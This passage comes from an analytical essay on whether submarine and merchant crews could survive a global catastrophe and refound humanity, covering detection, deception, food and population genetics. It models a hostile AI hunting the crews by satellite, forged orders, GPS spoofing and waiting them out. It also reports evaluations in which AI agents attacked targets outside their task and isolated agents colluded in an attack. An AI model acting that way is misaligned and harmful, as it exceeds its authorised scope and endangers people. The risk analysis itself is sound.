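Switching off the transponder would therefore give a crew some time. A ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 620 km a day, so a day after its last signal it could be anywhere in a circle of 1.2 million square kilometres. After five days the circle would cover 30 million, about 8 per cent of the world's ocean. If each radar image covered a square 250 km across, searching the whole circle once would take about 20 images after one day and almost 500 after five. A patient attacker with working satellites could easily manage this. An AI could run the satellites without human operators as long as the ground stations had power.

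The attacker would still have to get a weapon to each ship it found. Merchant ships spend about half their time at sea, so some 40,000 are under way at any moment. If one in a thousand escaped, forty ships would be left, with about 800 people aboard in total.

An attacker might reasonably ignore most ships at sea, because a typical cargo ship runs out of food within a couple of months and its crew must then go ashore or starve. The attacker would have more reason to hunt the few ships that could stay out much longer, such as grain carriers and well-equipped fishing vessels.

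### Finding submarines

The question of detection is older and more disputed for submarines. By 2019, critics were asking whether the United States should spend about $128 billion on new missile submarines that better sensors might expose (Cote, 2019, *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*). The dispute has intensified since, partly because of machine learning.

Navies detect submarines mainly by sound. They listen with passive sonar, which makes no noise, or send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes. Other methods detect a submarine's effects on its surroundings. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, describes satellite radar that can pick up faint ripples and temperature differences on the surface above a moving submarine. According to the article, fleets of networked drones could also patrol without tiring, and even the quietest submarines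 will become harder to hide.

In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) looked at broad areas of science that might affect submarine detection by the 2050s, when the next generation of missile submarines will still be in service. They concluded that the oceans would probably become broadly transparent, and expected efforts to counter the new sensors to become less effective. *Fluid Foundations* adds that much of the improvement comes from civilian science, since climate researchers also want to measure the ocean in detail. An attacker could use those instruments as well as military ones.

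By contrast, Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar sound offered a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. In his view, none of the technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to the missile submarines that can survive today.

The two forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Sanchez is writing about the near future and boats that are already hard to find, while Bradbury and colleagues are writing about the 2050s. Sanchez's evidence is more relevant to a catastrophe in the next few years. His finding about sonar is still worrying, because the improvement comes from better signal processing, which an AI attacker would be especially good at. Better processing can pick out a faint sound from the noise, but only if the sound reaches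 the sensor.

The range at which a listening sensor can detect a vessel depends on how loud the vessel is. Udinmwen (2026), in *A new off-grid fiber-optic system spots underwater targets 100km out*, reports that 35 navies are lining up to test a Dutch company's listening cable. The 100 km range is for an oil tanker, which is far louder than a missile submarine. Suppose that the submarine gives off a ten-thousandth of the tanker's sound power and that sound spreads evenly in all directions. Sound intensity then falls with the square of the distance, so the cable would detect the submarine at a hundredth of the range, or about 1 km. Sound in the sea does not spread so simply, but the tanker figure cannot be used for a quiet submarine.

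Quantum magnetometers, which measure the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, have a similar limit. The disturbance falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect the hull only ten times as far away, even if nothing else interfered. Chinese researchers have mounted a quantum magnetometer on a drone to cover blind spots in places like the South China Sea, according to BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good*, although most such sensors are still prototypes.

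Much of the evidence also comes from governments and companies with a reason to exaggerate. *Billion-dollar coffins?* describes many of the claims as speculative and says a good number come from China. It predicts that busy sea lanes and coastal waters will be closely watched, while remote, deep water will stay hard to search. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's "Transparent Oceans" programme shows ambition but not yet the capacity to challenge American submarines, and warned that little public information is available.

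Warmer seas may help submarines hide in some places. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* summarises modelling by NATO scientists in which a warmer surface bends sound downwards and shortens the range of sonar in the North Atlantic and western Pacific. *Climate change may make it harder to spot submarines* (2025) reports that the detection range falls from 60 km to 20 km in the Bay of Biscay but rises from 10 km to 45 km in the Sea of Japan. The area that one sensor covers therefore shrinks by a factor of nine in the Bay of Biscay and grows about twentyfold in the Sea of Japan. The modelling uses a worst-case scenario for greenhouse gas emissions that most scientists now think unrealistic.

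Some fleets are also easier to find than others. Stefanick argues that Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home because American attack submarines could detect them farther out. Russian and Chinese bases are near American allies, who can watch submarines leave. An AI that had taken over American sensors would therefore have a better chance of finding Russian and Chinese crews than American ones. If it had also read the US Navy's records, it might know roughly where the American submarines were and when they were due back.

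All of these writers ask whether missile submarines can still deter a nuclear attack, which is a different question from whether the species would survive. A few boats would be enough for survival, but they would have to stay hidden for months. Suppose that thirty nuclear submarines are at sea and each has a 1 per cent chance a day of being found and sunk. After 205 days, 13 per cent would remain, or about four boats. At 0.1 per cent a day, about 24 would remain. Nobody knows what the rate would be if an AI were hunting them, and it would change as the hunt went on.

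The sea would get quieter once merchant ships stopped, making submarines easier to hear. When shipping in Canada's Bay of Fundy fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001, underwater noise dropped by about 6 decibels. Under a simple model of how sound spreads, a drop that large doubles the distance at which a sensor can hear a submarine. But the attacker's equipment would also be deteriorating, since seabed listening cables run to shore stations that need power, and patrol aircraft need fuel and mechanics.

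The AI would also have a special reason to look for missile submarines, because their missiles could destroy data centres and power stations. To use them this way, a crew would need to know what had attacked them and where to aim, and firing would reveal their position. Turchin and Green designed a dedicated refuge submarine that would be painted yellow and send out a constant signal, so that navies would not mistake it for a warship. It would also have a switch to turn the signal off.

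### Deceiving and disabling crews

An attacker may not need to search for a vessel if it can trick the crew into reporting their position. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, radio messages told the U-boats still at sea to surface, report their positions and surrender. Most of the crews did so. Two ignored the messages and took their boats to Argentina, where they surrendered in July and August. The orders were genuine, but a convincing forgery would have had the same effect.

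Navies encrypt their messages, and crews use codes kept aboard to verify orders to launch missiles. These checks show that a message came through the navy's own system, but not that a person wrote it. If an AI controlled the transmitters and encryption keys ashore, a false order to return would look like any other order. A captain near the end of a patrol would already be expecting an order to return.

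Merchant crews would be easier to fool than submarine crews, because they get their instructions by email and phone. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else was an AI-generated copy of a colleague. A captain who heard from what seemed to be a familiar manager that one port was safe would have little reason to doubt it, particularly if food was running out.

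Ships also depend on satellite navigation, whose signals an attacker can fake. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas sent false signals to a large yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The crew thought the yacht was drifting off its route and steered to correct it, which put it on a different course. No alarm sounded, and the chart still showed a straight line. In June 2017, at least twenty ships in the Black Sea reported that their navigation equipment placed them at an airport.

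False position readings alone would seldom kill a crew in mid-ocean, where there is nothing to hit. Merchant officers learn to navigate by the sun and stars, and submarines can track their own movements for long periods without outside signals. False readings are more dangerous near land, where a ship could run aground or sail to the wrong place. Faked positions can also mislead an attacker who is searching for ships. In June 2021, faked transponder data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching a Russian naval base in Crimea while a webcam showed both of them moored in Odesa.

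Attacks on shipping companies' computers have so far hurt ports more than ships. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk. It disabled bookings and stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 terminals. Staff needed about ten days to rebuild the network, but the ships kept sailing. Losing container terminals would matter little to a crew after a global catastrophe. An attack on a ship's engine and generator controls would be more serious, though engineers can run much of this machinery by hand.

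AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with its cyber safeguards switched off. It attacked targets outside its task through their software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

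In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that tests AI models, describes the incident. It is evidence of the agents' general skill, including how well they can work together, but it did not involve a ship, so it provides little evidence of how well vessels would withstand an attack.

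A submerged submarine is a much harder target than a company connected to the internet. Turchin and Green count this among its advantages, since computer viruses and attacks by narrow AI can't reach it for most of a patrol. The slow stream of text it receives leaves little room for malicious software. But the software aboard came from shore, and an attacker could have tampered with it before the boat sailed. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no connection to the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a memory stick.

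A cautious crew could transmit nothing, ignore every order and track its position by dead reckoning. That would make the crew hard to deceive, but it would also cut them off from genuine help. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets and newspapers about the end of the Second World War as enemy tricks. He kept hiding until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. A submarine crew could not hold out nearly that long, and anyone they would trust to call them in might be dead.

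### Waiting for crews to come ashore

The attacker's easiest plan might be to wait for the submarines to run out of food. The longest known British patrol lasted 217 days. A crew that had loaded a year's reserve of rice might stay out for about a year and a half, and five years is a likely upper limit for the machinery. An AI that could keep going for a year would outlast nearly every crew now at sea. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this argument about humanity in general in its reply to RAND, since an AI that had gained control would have no deadline.

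If the AI waited for crews to come ashore, the difficulty would depend on how much coast it had to watch. Nuclear submarines use about twenty home bases worldwide, and guarding those would be easy compared with searching the ocean. But a crew that suspected an attack could land somewhere else. The world has roughly 356,000 km of coastline, so a guard post every 50 km would need about 7,000 posts, each with sensors, power and a weapon that still worked after months of salt and storms. Satellites could replace many of the sensors by spotting fires, lights or a large vessel at anchor, but something would still have to reach the place and kill the people there.

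An empty island would offer only partial protection. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* points out that even remote islands can be reached by air and sea, and suggests adding underground or underwater shelters. A crew arriving by submarine could shelter in the boat for as long as it could still dive.

The RAND team doubted that today's AI could wait at all. Its report, as quoted by The Sociable, says that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Large data centres draw as much electricity as a city, and their backup generators usually hold only a few days of fuel. Power stations need fuel deliveries and repairs, and cooling systems need water or maintenance. If this infrastructure shut down within a month, most missile-submarine crews would still have food.

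But an AI waiting for a few dozen submarines would not need most of that infrastructure. A small group of computers running on solar panels and batteries might be enough to watch satellite images and direct some weapons. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days, a failure rate of about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, two-thirds of the processors would still be working after five years without repair. Failures in power supplies, cooling and network equipment would lower that share, and the batteries would wear out too. Even so, some part of such a system could plausibly last longer than a submarine's food.

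An AI would have more trouble keeping its weapons working than its computers. Aircraft need fuel, runways and mechanics, and drones left outdoors near the sea corrode. Without capable repair robots, the AI would lose them one by one, and it might have no working weapon near where a crew landed. The RAND report therefore treats an AI's survival without human maintainers as a separate requirement. Robots that could mine, manufacture and repair on their own would remove this limit, and the crews would then gain almost nothing by waiting.

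An AI that lacked such robots could keep some people alive to do the work, perhaps whole towns around power stations and chip factories, until it could replace them. In that case the crews at sea would not be the last humans, and extinction would depend on what happened in the towns. The AI could also use these people to greet a crew at the dock.

A crew offshore would struggle to tell whether the attacker had stopped working. A dark coast and a silent radio might mean that it had failed or was waiting, and lights and a friendly voice might come from survivors or from the attacker. As in a pandemic, the crew could watch from a distance for weeks and then send a few volunteers ashore first. But an attacker that understood this plan could leave the volunteers unharmed until the others followed.

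## Landing, founding a population and preparing crews for it

A crew that reaches a safe shore must grow or catch its own food from then on, and some of its members must have children. Navies and shipping companies choose people who can run machinery, a skill that is useful for the first few years ashore but much less so after that.

### What a crew brings ashore

A submarine crew of 140 includes mechanics, electricians, navigators, cooks and at least one medic, and they are used to repairing things with whatever is aboard. A merchant crew of twenty has fewer people in each trade. Both have hand tools, rope, charts, a small workshop and a steel hull to sleep in while they build better shelter.

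Turchin and Green want the submarine to dock at a good port and supply the settlement with electricity. A village of 140 people might use about 100 kilowatts, and a missile submarine's generators can produce several thousand. But the reactor needs trained operators and spare parts, and the crew would have to shut it down for good when either ran out. A merchant ship's generators would stop when the fuel was gone.

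Few vessels carry seeds for planting, livestock or anyone who has farmed for a living. Some stored food would grow if planted, including dried beans and potatoes, but the crew would have to set it aside before the cooks used it. White rice would not grow, because milling removes the part of the grain that sprouts. A ship carrying wheat would have far more seed than its crew could sow, though the variety might grow poorly where they land.

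The area to plant is manageable. A crew of 140 needs about 31 tonnes of grain a year. With hand tools and no fertiliser they might harvest a tonne per hectare, so they would need roughly 40 hectares, less than a third of a hectare per person, to feed themselves and keep seed for the next year. The first harvest would still be months away, and it might fail.

The Franklin expedition shows how badly a well-equipped crew can do ashore. In 1845 two Royal Navy ships sailed for the Arctic with about three years of food, and ice trapped them. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families lived by hunting. Luisa Rodriguez takes this case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in her Effective Altruism Forum analysis of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. Henrich also describes the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia, whose members ate nardoo, a local plant that slowly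 depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless it is prepared correctly.

Rodriguez expects most survivors of a modern catastrophe to have more time to learn than these explorers did, because they could live on leftover food and supplies for a year to a decade. A crew would have that time only if it landed near a town. An uninhabited island would be the safest place to avoid infection, but it would have no leftover food.

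In a 2008 book chapter, Robin Hanson argued that about a hundred survivors could not keep industry going and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He suggested stocking refuges with people who already live by hunting, gathering or subsistence farming, and with their tools. By that standard, a submarine crew is a poor choice, although its mechanics would be very useful if they landed where there were machines and fuel to salvage.

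### How few women are at sea

No women served in American submarine crews until after the navy lifted its ban in 2010. Navy Times' *Navy expects to have first female submarine commander by 2028* (2024) reports that 712 women were assigned to submarines, just under 5 per cent of a force of more than 15,000. At that share, 90 to 170 women are at sea in American submarines on an ordinary day.

Women are not spread evenly across the fleet. The navy aims for at least 20 per cent women in each mixed crew, or 28 in a crew of 140. At that rate, 712 women would be enough for about 25 of the navy's more than eighty crews, so most crews have very few women or none.

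Women make up a smaller share of crews on merchant ships. In the 2024 survey by the IMO and the women's shipping association WISTA, women were 1 per cent of the seafarers employed by the surveyed organisations. PortNews' *New BIMCO/ICS Seafarer Workforce Report warns of serious potential officer shortage* gives the 2021 estimate of 24,059 women, about 1.3 per cent of the workforce. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping found in 2026 that the number of women is growing mostly among officers.

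The cruise lines' association says 94 per cent of these women work on cruise ships, according to the Port of Seattle. If both figures are right, about 22,600 women work on cruise ships, which would be 5 to 7 per cent of the cruise workforce estimated earlier. Cruise companies typically report that women make up closer to a fifth of their staff, so the count of certificated seafarers probably misses many hotel staff. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Gender gap may worsen maritime workforce shortage, IMO, WMU warn* reports that women in shipping often work in catering and hospitality jobs, which offer few routes into technical work.

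The remaining 6 per cent are about 1,400 women among some 1.5 million other merchant sailors, or about one in a thousand. This makes the crews more than two weeks from port much less important for founding a population. They number 25,000 to 100,000 sailors, of whom perhaps 25 to 100 are women, scattered over thousands of ships.

A cruise ship has far more potential mothers than any other vessel. If it carries 3,000 passengers, half of them women, and a fifth of those women are between 20 and 40, it has 300 women in that age range, not counting the crew. But cruise ships are the most likely to have an infection aboard, and they run out of food within weeks.

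### Minimum viable population

Small populations die out for several reasons, and inbreeding is the best known. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that have no effect unless a child inherits the same one from both parents. Relatives are more likely to share such variants, and after a few generations in a small group, everyone is related. Turchin and Green judge inbreeding harmful but survivable. They cite research showing that marriage between first cousins raises the rate of birth defects from about 3 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. In Pakistan, repeated marriages between relatives have doubled infant mortality.

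Chance is more dangerous to a very small group. A storm can drown the only people who know how to fish, or most of the children in one generation can be boys. Suppose one birth in a hundred kills the mother, a typical rate before modern medicine. If seven women have six children each, the chance that at least one of them dies in childbirth is 34 per cent, and one death removes a seventh of the group's mothers. In a group with seventy women, each woman faces the same risk, but the losses are closer to the average and the group can withstand them.

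Conservation biologists often use the "50/500 rule". A population of 50 is supposed to be enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. The numbers refer to effective population size, which depends on how many men and women have children. If every man has an equal chance of being a father, the formula is:

effective size = (4 × men × women) ÷ (men + women)

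A group of 133 men and seven women has an effective population size of only 27, because every child's mother must be one of the seven women. If each woman has children with only one man, the effective size falls to about 14. A group of 70 men and 70 women would have an effective size of 140.

Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook argued in 2014 that the numbers in the 50/500 rule should be doubled, to 100 and 1,000. Defenders of the original rule replied that the evidence did not justify the change, and some conservation geneticists object to treating either number as a line between survival and extinction. A population loses a share of its genetic variety equal to 1/(2 × effective size) in each generation. At an effective size of 27, that is about 2 per cent, which does little harm if the group grows quickly, but the damage builds up if it stays small for many generations.

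Historical cases suggest that a population can survive falling below the threshold. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Several genetic diseases are more common among them, but their numbers still grew rapidly. The people of Tristan da Cunha descend from about fifteen settlers, and their community has lasted for two centuries, although asthma is unusually common there.

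Turchin and Green think one submarine crew could be enough to found a population, though this is not guaranteed. They cite genetic studies suggesting that groups of around 70 people colonised Polynesia and the Americas. The Polynesian study used DNA inherited only from mothers and estimated that about 70 women settled New Zealand, so the whole party was probably at least twice as large. The American figure is an effective population size, which is normally well below the number of people present, and later work has put it nearer 250. These migrants also arrived knowing how to live off the land.

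Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. In Scientific American, Vermeer gives a higher figure of a few thousand, without a calculation. The figures differ partly because the writers are asking different questions. Seventy people may be enough to found a population when things go well, while a few thousand allows for bad harvests and epidemics.

### One crew, and ten

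For a crew of 140, the size of the next generation depends far more on the number of women than on the total number of people. Suppose each woman has six children, of whom four live to become parents, two of each sex. The number of women then doubles every generation, or about every 25 years. The table compares a crew with the current average share of women in American crews, one that meets the navy's 20 per cent target, and one that is half women, and then does the same for ten such crews that manage to join up.

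| Group | Women | Effective size | Children who become parents | Years until there are 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crew, 5% women | 7 | 27 | 28 | 180 |
| One crew, 20% women | 28 | 90 | 112 | 130 |
| One crew, 50% women | 70 | 140 | 280 | 95 |
| Ten crews, 5% women | 70 | 266 | 280 | 95 |
| Ten crews, 20% women | 280 | 896 | 1,120 | 45 |
| Ten crews, 50% women | 700 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 15 |

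Ten crews with today's average share of women total 1,400 people but have only as many women as one balanced crew, so the two populations grow at the same speed. The extra men do not increase the number of births, but they can dig, fish and build, and they add some genetic variety.

A crew with seven women would also shrink before it grew. Forty years after landing, most of the original 140 would be dead or too old for heavy work, and 28 younger adults would be feeding the survivors as well as their own children. The crew would lose much of its technical knowledge over the same period. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping report that 58 per cent of senior merchant officers are over 40, so many would be past sixty before anyone born ashore could replace them.

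Turchin and Green expect a colony to have several thousand people at best a century after landing, and a million after nearly three hundred years. The balanced crew in the table would have more than 2,000 adults after a hundred years, which roughly fits the first estimate. The crew with seven women would have about 220.

Even these numbers hold only if every woman aboard can have six children and wants to. Some would be infertile or too old, and others would refuse. Seven women among 133 men, with no law to protect them, would be in danger of coercion. Men on American submarines have already secretly filmed female crew members in showers and changing areas, in a series of cases recounted by Navy Times.

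Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, is the nearest historical parallel. Nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled there in 1790 with six Polynesian men, eleven women and a baby girl. The mutineers had taken many of the women by force or trickery. After one mutineer's partner died, he took the partner of a Polynesian man, and fighting followed. Within four years of the landing, all the Polynesian men and five of the mutineers were dead. By 1808 only one man was left, with several women and about two dozen children, and by 1856 the island had about 190 people.

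Pitcairn's population grew even after nearly all the men had died, so a dozen women can be enough to found a population. But the island was warm and fertile, and the Polynesians among the settlers knew its crops. A crew with no farmers would be unlikely to do as well.

Turchin and Green suggest carrying frozen sperm, eggs and embryos to increase genetic variety. Sperm would be the easiest to use, but a crew with 133 men already has many potential fathers. An embryo would bring new genes from both parents but would still need a woman to carry it. Turchin and Green note that fertility treatment often produces twins or triplets, which would speed up population growth, but such births are riskier without a hospital. The stored cells need liquid nitrogen, which slowly boils away, so the survivors would need a way to make more.

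### Meeting other crews and choosing a place

Crews would have to meet fairly soon, because a woman who is 30 when she lands has perhaps ten or twelve years left to have children. The main difficulty would be knowing where to go, rather than covering the distance. If thirty submarines were spread evenly over the oceans, each would be about 3,500 km from the next, or eight days away at 10 knots.

Merchant ships on ocean routes carry radios that can reach other ships thousands of kilometres away, so their crews could arrange a meeting within days. Submarine crews could do the same, but transmitting would be dangerous if anyone was hunting them. Navies could avoid this risk by agreeing on meeting places in advance. Turchin and Green want each refuge submarine to carry clear instructions on where and how to start again, and suggest that several boats could gather to form a larger population.

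Rodriguez roughly estimated how far apart groups of survivors on land would be, assuming 800,000 people spread evenly over the Earth. Groups of ten would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another group, and groups of a hundred an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She expects fires, radios and visits to the same abandoned cities to bring people together sooner. She says she spent only about an hour on this question, and her calculation leaves out oceans and mountains.

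Fear might keep crews apart even if they could talk to one another. Each would know that the others might be infected, and a crew that had stayed healthy would have no immunity. Rodriguez thinks survivors could avoid one another for months or years, but doubts that thousands of groups would do so for a whole generation. For crews with few women, a ten-year delay could be almost as bad as one lasting a generation.

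Turchin and Green list Pacific and Alaskan islands, Kerguelen, and South Georgia as possible sites for a base. Uninhabited islands are usually hard to live on. Many Pacific atolls have little fresh water, and Kerguelen and South Georgia, near the Antarctic, are too cold for most crops. But Kerguelen has fish, seals, rabbits and a wild cabbage that sailors once ate to prevent scurvy, so a crew might spend a few months there while deciding where to settle.

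New Zealand or Tasmania would be much better for farming. If a pandemic had killed everyone there, the crew would find houses, tools, seed shops and millions of sheep. The crew would first have to be confident that the disease had gone. A large submarine would also need a deep harbour, or enough small boats to carry everything ashore.

### Survivors on land

Most catastrophes that spared crews at sea would spare even more people on land, and those people would usually be better able to start again. Tristan da Cunha, for example, is some 2,400 km from its nearest inhabited neighbour, so a disease that missed a submarine because of its isolation could easily miss the island too. Its roughly 240 inhabitants live in families and already grow potatoes, keep cattle and sheep, and catch fish.

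Even a tiny fraction of the people on land would also include far more women of childbearing age than the submarine crews. If only one person in a million survived there, about 8,000 people would be left. With a typical mix of ages, some 1,800 of them would be women of childbearing age. All the nuclear submarines at sea would add 130 to 280 women, and only if every navy had the same share of women in its submarine crews as the American navy.

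Rodriguez thinks the chance of extinction passes 50 per cent when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. Even if 99.99 per cent of people died and infrastructure and the climate were severely damaged, she thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely. She wrote "fairly likely" in one sentence of her post, but she wrote the opposite in her summary and conclusion, and a commenter pointed out the slip.

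Her main reason is that many separate groups would all have to die out. If 800 groups of 1,000 people each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 3,000. With the same odds, thirty submarine crews would have a 74 per cent chance of all dying out. The real chance for crews would probably be higher, because they share the same weaknesses.

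A submarine could be a better refuge than an island in one kind of catastrophe, a deliberate attempt to kill everyone. The attacker could find Tristan da Cunha on a map and send a pathogen or a drone there, but could not look up the position of a missile submarine. Even then, the danger would have to pass before the crew's food ran out.

Turchin and Green reply, much as Beckstead does, that an organised crew could help scattered survivors to recover. They argue that, without help, a few thousand injured and unprepared people might die out one group at a time. They also want crews to practise rescuing and transporting people as part of ordinary disaster relief.

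This is a more convincing role than founding a population alone, because it does not depend on the number of women aboard. Rodriguez's scattered groups are weakest where water separates them, and a ship could bring several together until they had enough people to sustain a population. A grain ship could feed them for years. The crew might carry a disease, so they would need to stay away from each group for a few weeks before landing.

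By Rodriguez's estimates, such help could decide whether humanity survived if fewer than about 80,000 people were left on land. If millions survived, it would only make recovery faster and less miserable.

### Turchin and Green's proposals

Turchin and Green put forward a series of projects, starting with small changes to existing submarines. They describe the costs and dates as preliminary.

| Project | Cost, US dollars | Earliest date | People | Time without the surface |
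|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing submarines given a second mission | 1–100 million | 2020 | About 1,000 | 4 months |
| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | About 1 billion | 2025 | 100–300 | 6 months |
| One new refuge submarine | 2 billion | 2030 | 200–500 | 2 years or more |
| One very large "Ark" | 20 billion | 2040 | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years |
| A fleet of about ten refuge submarines | 100 billion | 2040 | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more |
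| The same fleet, with an island port for each boat | 200 billion | 2040–2050 | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years |

In the cheapest project, navies would add women, seeds, textbooks and several tonnes of survival equipment to boats already in service. Turchin and Green think this would create 20 to 60 refuges if half of each crew were women. Their list of supplies for settling on land includes hunting rifles, fishing nets, tents, knives, solar chargers and protective suits for the first trips ashore.

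Seeds and books would cost very little for each boat, but a navy cannot make its crews half female in a few years. In the 2024 fiscal year, women were 20.3 per cent of new American submarine officers and 9.5 per cent of new enlisted submariners, according to Navy Times. The overall share of women will keep rising, but at those recruitment rates it would remain well below half.

The second project would strip the weapons and secret equipment from a retired submarine and fill the space with food and tools. An international crew would run it, perhaps under the United Nations flag. The billion-dollar cost is plausible, since the US Navy spent roughly that much on each of the four Ohio-class boats it converted to carry cruise missiles in the 2000s. The six months in the table is much shorter than the five years Turchin and Green calculate for an Ohio-class boat filled with supplies, and they do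 not explain the difference.

The prices for the larger projects are harder to believe. Turchin and Green's table lists a new refuge submarine at $2 billion, but elsewhere in the paper they price one of the navy's next missile submarines at $6 billion, and the expected price has risen since. They list the Ark at $20 billion in the table but give a price of up to $100 billion in the text. Their prices also seem to leave out running costs, although by their figures the United States would spend twice as much maintaining its new missile submarines as building them.

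No navy is known to have adopted any of these projects, although the earliest dates for the first two have passed. The clearest change since 2017 is that more women serve in the crews. Turchin and Green wrote that the US Navy had selected 50 women for its Ohio-class boats in 2016, and that too few women were at sea for a sustainable population. By late 2024 the submarine force had 712 women. In April of that year the navy received USS New Jersey, the first submarine with sleeping quarters designed for both sexes, and it plans to have 39 mixed crews by 2033.

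None of this was related to refuges. The navy found that more women wanted to join and stay than it had expected. It chose the 20 per cent target partly because research suggested that members of a group that large are less likely to be marginalised.

Money for a dedicated refuge would be hard to find. Turchin and Green mention a planned telescope for spotting dangerous asteroids that was raising $1 million to $3 million a year towards a goal of $450 million. Their funding ideas include selling places aboard and making a reality television show. When they announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that many people would want to live on such a submarine or pay for it. The reply was that people hoping to go to Mars could serve a year aboard first, or that prestige and a salary could attract crews, as they do in navies.

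Vermeer would spend the money on making catastrophes less likely. In Scientific American, he recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. These measures would also help with the far more likely disasters that kill millions but don't threaten the species.

Turchin and Green largely agree with him about priorities. They call refuges a "Plan B" and warn that a large submarine project could take money from biosafety, asteroid defence or the development of safe AI. The project might also be obsolete by the time it was finished, since they expect a new design to take 10 to 30 years. They therefore favour small changes to existing submarines, which would take little money from anything else.
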